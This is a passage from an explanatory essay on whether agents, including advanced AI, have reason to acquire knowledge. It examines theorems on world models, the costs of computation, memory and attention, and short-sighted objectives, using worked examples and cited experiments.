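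Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but provides no independent evidence that other kinds of agent would develop one.

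An agent can also be competent without knowing everything. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound for the optimal agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. Such an agent could treat the transition as impossible and still meet the standard.

Theorem 2 concerns goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability. The proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any policy is compatible with any value of the probabilities from 0 to 1. Because the proof relies on this tie, it doesn't show that the agent can do without knowledge when actions differ. The agent must then know, in some sense, which action is most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know *how* likely any action is to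 work.

Both theorems are about a single agent that is competent at many goals, and the procedure compares what that agent does when given different goals. Suppose we replaced this agent with specialists that can each pursue only one goal. A researcher could still recover the probability of a dry landing by running the procedure on all of them, but no specialist would have to know it. The specialist for *k* = 7 only has to press the red button, which shows that the probability is at most about 0.74. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't imply that a sand counter, a pi calculator and a paperclip maker would each have a model of the island.

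The theorem also shows only that an agent has knowledge, not that the agent sought it. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agents learned from records of random movement, so they acquired their models without choosing to explore. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### What to remember before the task arrives

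In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that controls something else, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that the theorem shows much less than its title claims. Under the theorem, a regulator is a model if its output is a function of the system's state, so a device that merely copies its input would qualify. A commenter on that piece adds that the theorem measures success by how predictable the outcome is, so a regulator that reliably lets the streets fill with garbage would count as good. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original to systems whose outcomes are partly random, but a result that Wentworth derives is more useful here.

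It concerns an agent that sees some data about the world and chooses what to store before it knows its task. When the agent later learns the task, it has to act on what it stored, because it can't look at the data again.

Suppose a machine's observations leave it either 60% or 70% sure that the ore is in the northern valley. If its only task will be to pick a valley, it needs to remember only "north", since it would dig there in either case. But suppose the task may instead be to accept or decline a bet that wins 1 if the ore is in the north and loses 2 if it isn't. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of northern ore is above two-thirds, so the machine should decline at 60% and accept at 70%. If it remembers only "north", it can't tell whether to accept. If it might face bets at any odds, it has to remember the exact probability.

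Wentworth's proof generalises this example. If two sets of data lead to the same probabilities about the world, the same choice is best in every task, so the agent has no reason to distinguish between them. But if the probabilities differ and the possible tasks are varied enough, the best choice differs in at least one task, so an optimal agent has to distinguish between the two sets. The smallest memory that allows optimal choices therefore holds exactly the agent's updated probabilities. It keeps everything that the data revealed about the relevant part of the world and leaves out the rest, such as the order in which the agent saw things.

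The argument needs four conditions: the agent chooses optimally, the task arrives after the data, storage takes enough resources that the agent keeps no more than it needs, and the possible tasks are varied. The argument depends mostly on the last condition, and "varied" has a precise meaning. As Wentworth says in the discussion, the agent has to keep a fact only if it would change what the agent should do, not just how well things turn out. If a coming storm will halve the output of every possible plan but the best plan stays the same, the agent doesn't need to remember the storm.

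Another commenter in that discussion applies the argument to neural networks, with the training data as the first batch and the network's connections as the memory. Someone else notes that the training examples may not be varied enough to meet Wentworth's last condition, and so expects a network to store information about the world only to the extent that it has mattered for performance so far. This seems sensible, since no real system meets the theorem's conditions exactly. An agent with limited memory would have to be even more selective about what it stores.

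Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, and that an agent in constant contact with its surroundings doesn't need to store a representation of them. Where this works, the agent can forget most of the facts and remember how to look them up.

Wentworth's argument starts after the data have arrived, so it is about keeping knowledge, not getting it. Combined with Good's theorem, it also gives a reason to get knowledge. If information would change the best choice in some task the agent thinks it may face, that information has positive value before the task arrives. The value can be tiny if the task is unlikely, so it may not justify much effort.

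### From one agent with many tasks to many agents with one goal

These results all concern one agent that may have to do many things, whereas the argument about advanced AI concerns many possible agents, each of which may have only one final goal and know what it is. The results carry over to that argument for only some kinds of knowledge.

Suppose that, in the earlier world of 1,000 facts, learning a fact in advance takes 1 unit of effort and gains 10 units in each task that depends on it. An agent that expects 100 random tasks, and won't be able to look things up later, should learn all 1,000 facts, because each fact will matter in half a task on average and is therefore worth 5 units. If there are instead 100 agents with one random goal each, any given fact is still worth 5 units to the group on average, but the chance that it matters to none of them is about 61%. Each agent should learn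 only the five facts that its own goal depends on. An agent has a reason to act on the total value of a fact across all the tasks only if it expects to do all of them itself.

The method of looking facts up does better, because it saves each single-goal agent four and a half hours. But an agent should learn the method only if learning it takes less time than the method saves. If learning it takes one hour, all 100 agents should do so. If it takes 20 hours, the agent with 100 tasks should learn it, because it will save 450 hours, but no single-goal agent should. Similarly, working out the laws of mechanics from scratch might be worthwhile for a machine with a thousand building projects, but not for a machine that only has to cross a stream. So even general knowledge is worth acquiring for a single-goal agent only if the agent will use it enough in pursuing its goal.

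Large goals often give an AI reason to learn broadly, because they break up into many smaller tasks. To make as many paperclips as possible, a machine has to find ore, build a furnace, replace its worn parts and protect its stores from the weather. It can't tell in advance which facts each task will depend on, so it has much the same reason to learn as an agent that expects many assignments. If each task depended on five new facts, even the method that takes 20 hours to learn would be worthwhile from the fifth task onwards. Wentworth's argument also applies to such a machine, since it has to decide what to remember before it knows what problem comes next.

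General knowledge is valuable to an agent with a single goal when pursuing that goal raises many different problems, not merely when the goal is long. A machine whose only goal is to walk around the same pond a million times has a very deep goal in the sense of Richens and colleagues, but it needs to know little more than the path. Most ambitious goals in the physical world probably raise many different problems, but not every goal that someone might give an AI does.

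Varied surroundings can have the same effect as varied tasks. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), which showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, meaning a model of what causes what. In the earlier result the environment varies rather than the goal, so it applies more directly to an agent that has one goal and must pursue it on many different islands.

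Adapting to a new environment also takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For example, a machine that knows a falling barometer needle accompanies storms can use this for any goal as long as nothing changes. If someone breaks the barometer, the machine also has to know that the needle doesn't cause the storms. Like Theorem 1, the earlier result shows what a competent agent must have learned. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will become competent or choose to learn.

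Current AI systems may have acquired much of their general knowledge before anyone gives them a goal. Zhu notes that the training text of language models extensively describes events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may produce an implicit model of the world. That general knowledge would then serve nearly every goal such a system might have, but the system would have little reason to seek it. The knowledge it still lacked would mostly be specific to its task, such as which file contains an error. An observer who didn't know its goal could more easily predict how it would look for information than what information it would look for. Knowledge of its own abilities is a partial exception. Text written before a system existed can't describe its abilities, so almost any new system with a demanding goal would have reason to find out what it can do.

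## Limits of computation, memory and time

Even a system that already knows a great deal needs time, energy or memory to learn more. Climbing the hill takes half a day, reading a survey uses electricity, and storing one map may leave no room for another. Someone can therefore accept that information never hurts when acquiring it takes no resources, and still object that real agents hardly ever get information that way. This is an objection to premise 4, that knowledge is usually worth more than the resources used to acquire it.

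### What a price does to the share of goals

With two acts, two equally likely states and random utilities between 0 and 1, learning the state without a penalty raised expected utility for half of all goals. Now suppose that learning it carries a penalty *c*, which is subtracted from the utility.

The goals that gain are those that favour a different act in each state. Without the information, an agent with such a goal has to pick the wrong act in one of the states, and it will choose to be wrong where that matters less. The information therefore saves it the smaller of its two possible losses, half of the time. To gain more than *c* on average, both possible losses must be greater than 2*c*. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by more than 2*c* with probability (1 − 2*c*)², so the share of goals for which the information is worth its price is

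$$\tfrac12\,(1-2c)^4$$

| Price of learning the state | Share of goals that should pay it | Average net gain over all goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.004 |

If acquiring information lowers utility by 0.05, a twentieth of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes, then a third of the goals that would otherwise give an agent reason to acquire it no longer do. This share is smaller for larger decisions. With ten acts and five states, by a rough estimate, about nine goals in ten should still give an agent reason to acquire the information even if doing so lowers utility by 0.1.

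Simulated heating systems show the same pattern. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways of controlling three buildings so as to keep people comfortable while emitting as little carbon dioxide as possible. One controller follows simple fixed rules and learns nothing. A second starts with no data, explores for a short commissioning period, and keeps improving its model of the building while it works. A third trained in a simulation of the same building for ten years beforehand, so it shows roughly what knowledge is worth when someone else has already paid for it. Emissions are in tonnes:

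| Building | Fixed rules | Learning on the job | Ten years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use building, Athens | 68.09 | 46.67 | 45.49 |
| Office block, Athens | 9.61 | 10.45 | 8.08 |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.74 | 20.02 | 19.75 |

In the mixed-use building, knowledge was useful and worth acquiring. In the seminar centre it was of little use, because the weather was so cold that the best policy was to heat the building for most of the year. The office block matters most for premise 4. The trained controller emitted 16% less than the fixed rules, so knowledge was useful there, but the controller that had to acquire it for itself did worse than the rules. A better learning algorithm might have reversed that result. The thesis suggests that learning did well in the mixed-use building because the controller could adjust the flow of air as well as the temperature. This fits the calculation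 above, in which having more possible actions made information more valuable.

### When a little information is worth nothing

An agent without the resources for a full investigation may also have little reason to do a small one. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the first small amount of information is often worth nothing. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, they showed in a seemingly general model that the marginal value of information starts at zero. Unless the information is useless, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range.

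Suppose a machine is 70% sure that the ore is in the northern valley rather than the southern one, and will lose four days if it digs in the wrong valley. It can get a report that names the right valley 60% of the time. Even if the report names the southern valley, the ore is still 61% likely to be in the northern one, so the machine will dig there either way. The report is evidence, but it is worth nothing to the machine because it can't change the decision. Only a report that is right more than 70% of the time can do that. A report that is right 80% of the time saves 0.4 days on average, one that is right 90% of the time saves 0.8, and a perfect one saves 1.2.

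Something similar happens when the choice is a matter of degree. Suppose the ore is equally likely to be in either of the two valleys, and the machine can camp anywhere on the road between them, with a loss that grows as the square of its distance from the ore. A report that is right 55% of the time moves the best campsite only slightly, and camping slightly away from the best site adds very little loss, so the report removes only 1% of the expected loss. A report that is right 60% of the time removes 4%, and one that is right 75% of the time removes 25%. If accuracy takes a lot of time or computation, the machine should either investigate thoroughly or not at all. Lange and Sprekeler's trained networks had a similar boundary, where a little exploration was worse than either extreme.

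The result has exceptions. A machine that must dig in one of two valleys, and thinks each equally likely to be the right one, will follow even a slightly informative report, so even the first small amount of information benefits it. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that the original proof assumes finitely many states and signals, which rules out most of the cases economists study. They give more general conditions. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a property of the information alone that makes its initial marginal value zero for every agent, whatever the agent's goals.

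Whether a small amount of information has value also depends on how the amount is measured. Instead of a report that is always available but only 60% accurate, the machine that is 70% sure might have a one-in-ten chance of getting a perfect report. That chance is worth a tenth of 1.2 days on average, so even this small amount of information has some value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another, adversarial way almost never does. Radner and Stiglitz's result is therefore a warning about weak evidence on a large question, and an agent that can get a complete answer to a small question can often avoid the problem.

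### Limited attention

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models agents that can observe everything but can't process it all. An agent's actions can depend on what it observes only through a channel of limited capacity, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The agent chooses which questions to use this capacity to answer.

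Economists can model the limit as a fixed number of bits or as a price per bit. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets the price as the value of using the same attention for other tasks. Suppose two valleys are equally likely, digging in the wrong one wastes *L* days, and each bit of information takes *p* days of attention. If the machine can design its own survey, the best one gives these odds of picking the right valley:

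$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=2^{L/p}$$

If a mistake wastes four days and learning one bit of information takes two, the machine should accept odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of being right. If learning a bit takes only one day, it should aim for sixteen to one, or 94%. It should never aim for certainty as long as attention takes any time. Among many such machines, some would dig in the wrong valley, apparently at random, even though they could have found the right answer. *Random Discrete Adjustment* shows that the best use of attention necessarily produces this kind of randomness when attention uses up time or other resources.

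A limit on attention also makes agents with different goals learn different things. Suppose the sand counter and the pi calculator are equally uncertain about the tide and the river. An error about the tide matters sixteen times as much to the sand counter as an equally large error about the river, and the reverse is true of the pi calculator. Under the usual assumptions of the theory (normally distributed quantities and losses that grow as the square of the error), each bit spent on a quantity cuts the expected loss from it to a quarter. The best ways of dividing the bits are then these:

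| Capacity | Sand counter | Pi calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 on the tide, 0 on the river | 0 on the tide, 2 on the river |
| 4 bits | 3 on the tide, 1 on the river | 1 on the tide, 3 on the river |
| 10 bits | 6 on the tide, 4 on the river | 4 on the tide, 6 on the river |

With two bits each, both machines learn something, but they have no knowledge in common. The objection from limited resources therefore weakens the claim that the *same* information helps nearly every goal more than the claim that *some* information does. A selective agent still selects something unless every available fact takes too many resources to learn. The objection also becomes weaker as capacity grows, and with ten bits each machine knows both quantities fairly well.

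### Limited memory

Memory can be scarce even when observation takes no effort. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) studies an agent that must eventually choose between two actions. The best action depends on whether the world is in a good state or a bad one. The agent receives one signal per round, and each round has a small chance of being the last. An agent with unlimited memory would count every signal, but this one has a fixed number of memory states and must decide how to use them.

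In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) describe how the best agent with limited memory behaves. Its memory states form a line from "surely good" to "surely bad". When it sees the strongest signal for either state of the world, it moves one step towards that end of the line with some probability. It ignores all other signals, even though they carry evidence, probably because it has too few memory states to record small differences and moving on a weak signal would blur the record of the strong ones. Once it reaches either end, it rarely moves back.

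Two agents that see the same evidence can therefore disagree. Suppose the world is bad but the early signals happen to be good. An agent that started near the good end will reach it and stay there, while one that started in the middle will stop short of it and later change its mind. Neither makes a mistake, given its memory. In a supplement to the paper, Wilson proves that more memory would still help them when information matters and a certain condition holds.

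Halpern and colleagues then consider a world that changes. In their example, it switches between a good and a bad state about once every thousand rounds. A risky action yields 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and a safe action yields 0. The agent sees one of four signals, but only in rounds when it takes the risky action, so after switching to the safe action it has to try the risky one again to find out whether the state has improved. An agent that always knew the state would average 0.5 per round, and random play would average 0. Their agent ignores two of the four signals and averages more than 0.4 with five memory states and more than 0.15 with two.

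The example only partly supports the objection. An agent can do nearly as well as possible while throwing away much of the evidence, so it won't necessarily keep evidence just because it's useful. But even an agent with two memory states does better by exploring occasionally than by always taking the safe option.

### A world bigger than the agent

Machine learning researchers have a more general version of the objection. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even after seeing unlimited data (Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, 2023). In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) conclude that such an agent must take in, keep and discard the right information.

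One experiment imitated a big world with Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that can in principle carry out any computation. A neural network took part of the row as input and predicted how it would look 16 steps later. Deeper networks predicted more accurately, so greater capacity did let the agent use more of the world.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of its environment, and therefore smaller than it, so it cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of the whole. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but such an agent cannot store a complete description of even one. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a complete model would have to include the agent itself, and a fully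 detailed model of the agent would be as big as the agent.

Good's theorem doesn't directly apply to an agent whose list of possible worlds leaves out the real one, because the proof takes averages over that list. Such an agent might wrongly expect an observation to help. But its beliefs about what will happen if it doesn't look rely on the same incomplete list, so this isn't a reason to avoid information in general.

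Limited memory can even make an agent gather more information over its lifetime. Suppose one machine can store a map of the whole island and another can store only a square kilometre. The first surveys each place once, but the second has to overwrite its map whenever it moves on, and survey the same ground again if it comes back. Proponents of the big world hypothesis similarly argue that an agent too small to learn a permanent solution should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current surroundings. In a talk, Javed recommends algorithms that use little computation and never stop learning. But an agent has no reason to look for information that it will forget before it can use it. Rentschler and Roberts tested this possibility by shortening their language model's memory.

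An agent can aim at something easier to learn than the best policy, instead of learning less about everything. For example, a machine might want to mine one of 1,000 valleys whose richness is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Finding the richest takes 1,000 surveys. If the machine's score is the richness of the valley it mines minus 0.005 for each survey, it does best to settle for the first valley with a richness of at least 0.9, which takes ten surveys on average. If each survey subtracts 0.02, it should settle for 0.8, which takes five on average.

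Arumugam and Van Roy, in *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), have the agent compute such a target. Their method comes from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much information a compressed message must keep to stay within a given amount of error. Here the error is the reward the agent gives up by not acting optimally, and the information is what it has to learn about its environment. The designer sets how much weight to give each, and the agent computes a target that balances the two accordingly. Because reward defines the error, agents with different reward functions will generally compute different targets in the same environment.

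### When thinking takes effort too

Information also has to be processed. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine an offer that pays $1,000 for correctly saying whether a given number is prime, takes $1,000 for a wrong answer, and pays $1 for declining to answer. A standard agent knows everything that follows from what it has seen, including whether the number is prime, so it should never decline, but a person without a computer should decline for most large numbers.

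One model of these limits has an agent choose an algorithm instead of an act, with its utility depending on both the result and how much computation the algorithm uses. If reading each piece of evidence takes some effort, the agent will stop after a certain amount and ignore the rest, even if the rest is freely available.

For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, each report about it is right 70% of the time, and a correct guess earns 1 point. If each report read loses the agent 0.02 points and it must fix the number of reports in advance, it should read five and go with the majority, which will be right 84% of the time. If each loses it 0.01 points, it should read eleven, and the majority will be right 92% of the time. An agent that can decide after each report whether to read another would stop once it was sure enough, as *Selective Memory Equilibrium* describes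 in its account of a classic problem from the statistician Abraham Wald. In either case, the agent leaves some reports unread, and early reports matter more than late ones.

In 1952, fifteen years before his theorem on free information, I. J. Good wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" because of the computation that better ones need (quoted in Halpern and Pass).

This leads to a regress, because an agent ought to work out whether information is worth gathering before gathering it, but that takes effort, so it ought first to work out whether the calculation is worthwhile, and so on. Halpern and Pass discuss a study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who found that older Harvard professors already enrolled in a health plan switched to new options much less often than new professors chose them. One explanation is that someone who is fairly happy with an existing plan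 may reasonably decide not to compare the plans carefully. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model doesn't escape the regress completely, because the agent needs probabilities for how long each algorithm will run and how good its answer will be, and calculating those also takes computation.

In their framework, choosing the best algorithm doesn't end the regress. For any particular number, the fastest correct algorithm prints the right answer without calculating anything, but an agent can identify that algorithm only if it already knows the answer. So choosing an algorithm makes sense only before seeing the particular problem, based on which problems are likely.

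Real agents stop the regress with habits that come from evolution, training or a designer. An agent with the rule "check the map before any trip longer than an hour" can follow it without calculating anything. The regress is no special obstacle to gathering information, since an agent that acts without looking hasn't calculated that this was best either. But it does make the argument less useful for prediction, because whether a bounded agent investigates depends partly on its habits, which may be wrong for the case at hand.

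### Whether better systems escape the objection

One reply is that knowledge can save computation as well as use it. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that holds a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. An agent that can try about a million combinations has roughly one chance in a million of opening it, so its expected winnings are about a dollar. If it learns the first 20 digits, only about a million combinations remain, and it is certain to win. By the standard formula, learning those digits is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the probability of any possible secret. When the formula accounts for the agent's limited computation, learning them is worth almost $1,000,000. Standard calculations can therefore understate the value of knowledge, most of all for the computationally limited agents that the objection is about.

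The reply works only where there is a computation to save. Halpern and Pass also imagine an informant who sends the product of two large primes and will reveal a secret to anyone who can factor it. An agent that can't factor the number gains nothing from receiving it, however valuable the secret.

Another reply is that a method for finding things out is general knowledge, so even very selective agents will share it. The earlier example of a method for looking up facts supports this. Limited attention strengthens the reply, because an agent that can take in only a few bits has more need to know which sources are useful. But methods also take resources, and their value depends on the task prior. In another version of the prime number problem, a correct answer is worth 10 and declining is worth 1. If half the numbers are prime, Halpern and Pass calculate that being told a reliable algorithm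 is worth nearly 9. If the numbers are random, most are not prime, so an agent that always answers "not prime" already gets close to 10, and the algorithm is worth very little.

The reply most relevant to advanced AI is that learning will take less computation, memory and time as systems improve. The usual rejoinder is that a more capable system could also do more with each hour, so the value of whatever it gives up by learning rises too.

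Which of these effects is larger depends on the goal. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips an hour, and an hour-long survey would make it 5% faster. For an order of 1,000 clips, the survey would save about half an hour, so the machine should skip it. If the machine were ten times as fast at everything, the survey would take six minutes and save about three, so the machine should still skip it. It could make 100 clips in those six minutes, the same number it made in an hour before, so the rejoinder is right for this goal.

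But suppose instead that the machine has to make as many clips as it can in eight hours. At the old speed, the survey gives up 100 clips to gain about 35. At the new speed, it still gives up 100 but gains about 395, so it has become well worth doing. The survey is also something the machine can speed up. Some information arrives only at the world's own pace, such as the range of the tide or whether a seedling survives the winter. If the machine has to stand and wait for such information, the ratio of benefit to cost changes as follows when the machine becomes ten times as fast:

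| | Fixed amount of work | Fixed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can speed up the search | About the same | About ten times better |
| The search goes at the world's pace | About ten times worse | About the same |

Greater capability therefore strengthens the case for learning most when an agent has an open-ended goal and can get the information by reading or calculating. It weakens the case when an agent has a small, well-defined job and would have to wait for an experiment. The table assumes that an agent does nothing else while it waits, which is often too pessimistic. In the heating study, the controller that planned with a learned model took on average 41 times as long to make each decision as the fastest controller, but every controller finished long before its next decision was due. The extra thinking used time that would otherwise have been idle, so it displaced almost no other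 work.

If Demski and Garrabrant are right that an agent is always smaller than the world that contains it, no increase in capacity would remove the limits altogether. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as a finite program running inside an environment that can simulate any computation, and they prove that no such program, whatever its size, can produce every pattern of behaviour. They then study an agent that seeks "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. This agent can always use more capacity, and if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could.

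The result depends on the agent's goal, so it doesn't prove that capable agents always have reasons to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity in practice by how much better an agent predicts its experience when it keeps learning than when it stops. By definition, an agent that stops learning scores zero. For most other goals, learning must improve decisions enough to justify the resources it uses, and in the Danish seminar centre even ten years of training didn't improve them.

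## Short-sighted objectives

An agent whose objective ignores later gains might pass up knowledge even when it is useful and easy to get, so the argument needs premise 5.

### Three ways to be short-sighted

Reinforcement learning researchers usually divide an agent's experience into steps and episodes. A step is a single action and its immediate result. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess, after which the environment resets. A step-myopic objective includes only the reward of the current step, so the discount factor between steps is zero. An episode-myopic objective includes all reward up to the end of the episode and none after it, so the discount factor between episodes is zero.

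A goal can also take little time to complete without being myopic. A machine sent to fetch milk may give equal weight to every minute until the milk arrives, but after that it has nothing left to do.

Suppose a machine fetches water from a stream every morning, and each morning is an episode. Searching for a better path would take 30 minutes and save ten minutes every morning, including the first. If the machine's objective counts every morning, it should search as long as it expects to make more than three trips. If the objective is episode-myopic, it should search only if searching took less than ten minutes. If the objective is step-myopic, it has no reason to search, or even to set out for the stream, unless something rewards each step along the way. A machine that has to fetch water only once should make the same choice as the episode-myopic machine. But if someone extended its job to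 a month, it would have a reason to make the 30-minute search, while the episode-myopic machine still wouldn't.

An AI with a goal it can finish may still have reason to keep learning. If its goal is to maximize the probability that it has made exactly 1,000 paperclips, it can keep recounting them, because any count might be wrong.

### How the horizon makes exploring worthwhile

An agent faces a slot machine with two arms. One always pays *p*. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent thinks every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent therefore expects the unknown arm to pay 1/2 on average. If it has only one pull, it should choose the unknown arm only if *p* is below 1/2, because it will have no chance to use what it learns.

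With two pulls, the agent can try the unknown arm, stay with it if it pays, and switch to the sure arm if it doesn't. A win raises the unknown arm's chance of paying next time to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3. If *p* lies between these two numbers, trying the unknown arm first gives an expected total of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\,p=\tfrac56+\tfrac{p}{2}$$

Pulling the sure arm twice gives 2*p*, so the unknown arm is the better start if *p* is below 5/9, or about 0.556. If the sure arm pays 0.54, for example, an agent with one pull should choose it, but an agent with two should start with the unknown arm. Doing so loses an average of 0.04 on the first pull but gains more than that on the second. The threshold rises to 0.591 with three pulls and 0.616 with four.

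For an agent that keeps pulling forever but discounts later rewards, this threshold is called the Gittins index. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines it as the sure payment per pull that makes the agent indifferent between the two arms. To calculate it, one guesses a payment, works backwards from a distant future to see whether the unknown arm is still worth trying, and adjusts the guess. When there are many unknown arms, the best policy is always to pull the one with the highest index.

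Katehakis and Derman (1985) tabulated the index for discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*. The value for 0.99 below comes from applying Edwards's method instead. The second column uses a rule of thumb from Goel and Goodman's *Lecture 5* (2009) that planning for *T* periods corresponds to a discount factor of about 1 − 1/*T*.

| Discount factor | Comparable number of pulls | Highest sure payment at which to try the unknown arm | Chance that the unknown arm is better than that |
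|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.559 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.621 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.703 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.870 | 13% |

In the last row, the unknown arm is probably worse than the sure one, and trying it once loses 0.37 on average. It is still worth trying, because the agent can drop a bad arm after a few pulls and keep a good one for a long time. A longer lifetime had the same effect in Lange and Sprekeler's problem.

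Katehakis and Derman considered how doctors should choose a treatment for one patient after another. Suppose one treatment has worked for 19 of 28 patients, another is untried, and every success rate was equally likely before any trials. A doctor who considers only the next patient should use the proven treatment, which has a 67% chance of working, compared with 50% for the new one. By their tables, a doctor with a discount factor of 0.75 should do the same, since the proven treatment has an index of 0.679 and the new one 0.621. At 0.9, the order reverses, with 0.691 for the proven treatment and 0.703 for the new one. The doctor has the same evidence and the same goal of curing patients in each case, and only the weight on later patients differs.

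### Removing the conditions for exploration one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts proposed that an agent rewarded only for results will learn to explore if tasks recur, the agent remembers what happened, and training gives it credit for later rewards. They tested this by weakening each condition separately, using the three-billion-parameter language model described earlier.

Their first environment was the three-armed slot machine, with one pull per episode. The second was Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward for reaching the goal in *t* steps was 1/*t*, so shorter routes were rewarded more. After each episode, the environment had a fixed chance of being replaced by a new one. In both environments, random play again scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

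The score on Frozen Lake fell as tasks became shorter, as it did on the slot machine. On Frozen Lake, it was 0.670 when a task lasted 30 episodes on average and −0.050 when the task changed after every episode.

To weaken memory, Rentschler and Roberts limited how many tokens of its recent record the model could see. (Tokens are the units in which a language model reads its input, in this case a list of actions, observations and rewards.)

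| Memory in tokens | Slot machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The model needed more memory on Frozen Lake, where a single episode takes many steps. On the slot machine it did somewhat better with 256 tokens than with 1,024, though the margins of error overlap. With 32 tokens it did no better than chance, which fits the earlier point that an agent has no use for information it will forget before acting on it.

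The third change matters most for premise 5. Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so training gave the model no credit for anything after the current episode. On Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. On the slot machine it hardly fell, even though each episode there is a single pull and training therefore counted only the reward from that pull.

Rentschler and Roberts had not expected this. Their explanation starts from Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. An agent using it draws a plausible payout rate for each arm at random from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Because the agent is uncertain about unfamiliar arms, they sometimes get the highest draw, and the agent tries them. A network trained with a zero discount should learn to predict the average payout of each arm, with no random draws. But Rentschler and Roberts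 suggest that the model's predictions depend so irregularly on the exact contents of its memory that they behave like random draws. They call this "pseudo-Thompson sampling" and say they have no theoretical proof of it.

As evidence, they ran the model repeatedly on the same slot machine and found that its choices varied between runs at first and became more uniform as it gained experience. This support is weaker than it seems, because each run began with a different record of random play in the model's memory. An agent that only acted on the evidence it had could also choose differently between runs at first, and its choices would become more uniform as the evidence accumulated.

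Part of the result may need no randomness. Suppose an agent initially thinks every payout rate is equally likely for each arm, and always pulls the arm that currently looks best. If its first pull fails, it lowers its estimate for that arm from 1/2 to 1/3. Its estimate for the other arms is still 1/2, so it switches. The agent will eventually leave any arm that pays less than half the time, even though it places no value on information. But if the first arm it tries pays 60% of the time, the agent has a one in three chance of staying with it forever, even if the next arm pays 90% of the time.

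The agent in this example learns about an arm only because pulling it produces both a reward and information. Climbing a hill to see where the ore lies produces only information, so an agent that ignores the future has no reason to do it. Frozen Lake is closer to the hill case, which may be why the zero discount hurt performance more there. The agent still scored 0.408, but it was only episode-myopic. It had a reason to look for the goal during the current episode, and it remembered what it found in the next one.

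Three features of the design limit what the experiment can show. The training records came from random play, so even a short-sighted model was trained on results from every arm. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the model's memory with random experience. If any of that experience came from the environment under test, the model had information it hadn't explored to get. They also used reward as their main measure of exploration, but an agent can earn a high reward without exploring much. In some Frozen Lake trials, the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

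### Far-sighted training that produces short-sighted agents

Training an agent on an objective that counts later rewards doesn't guarantee that it will learn to explore to get them. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) studied agents that had to gather their own training experience and were trained to maximise total reward over a whole sequence of episodes, which is an ideal objective by the standard of premise 5.

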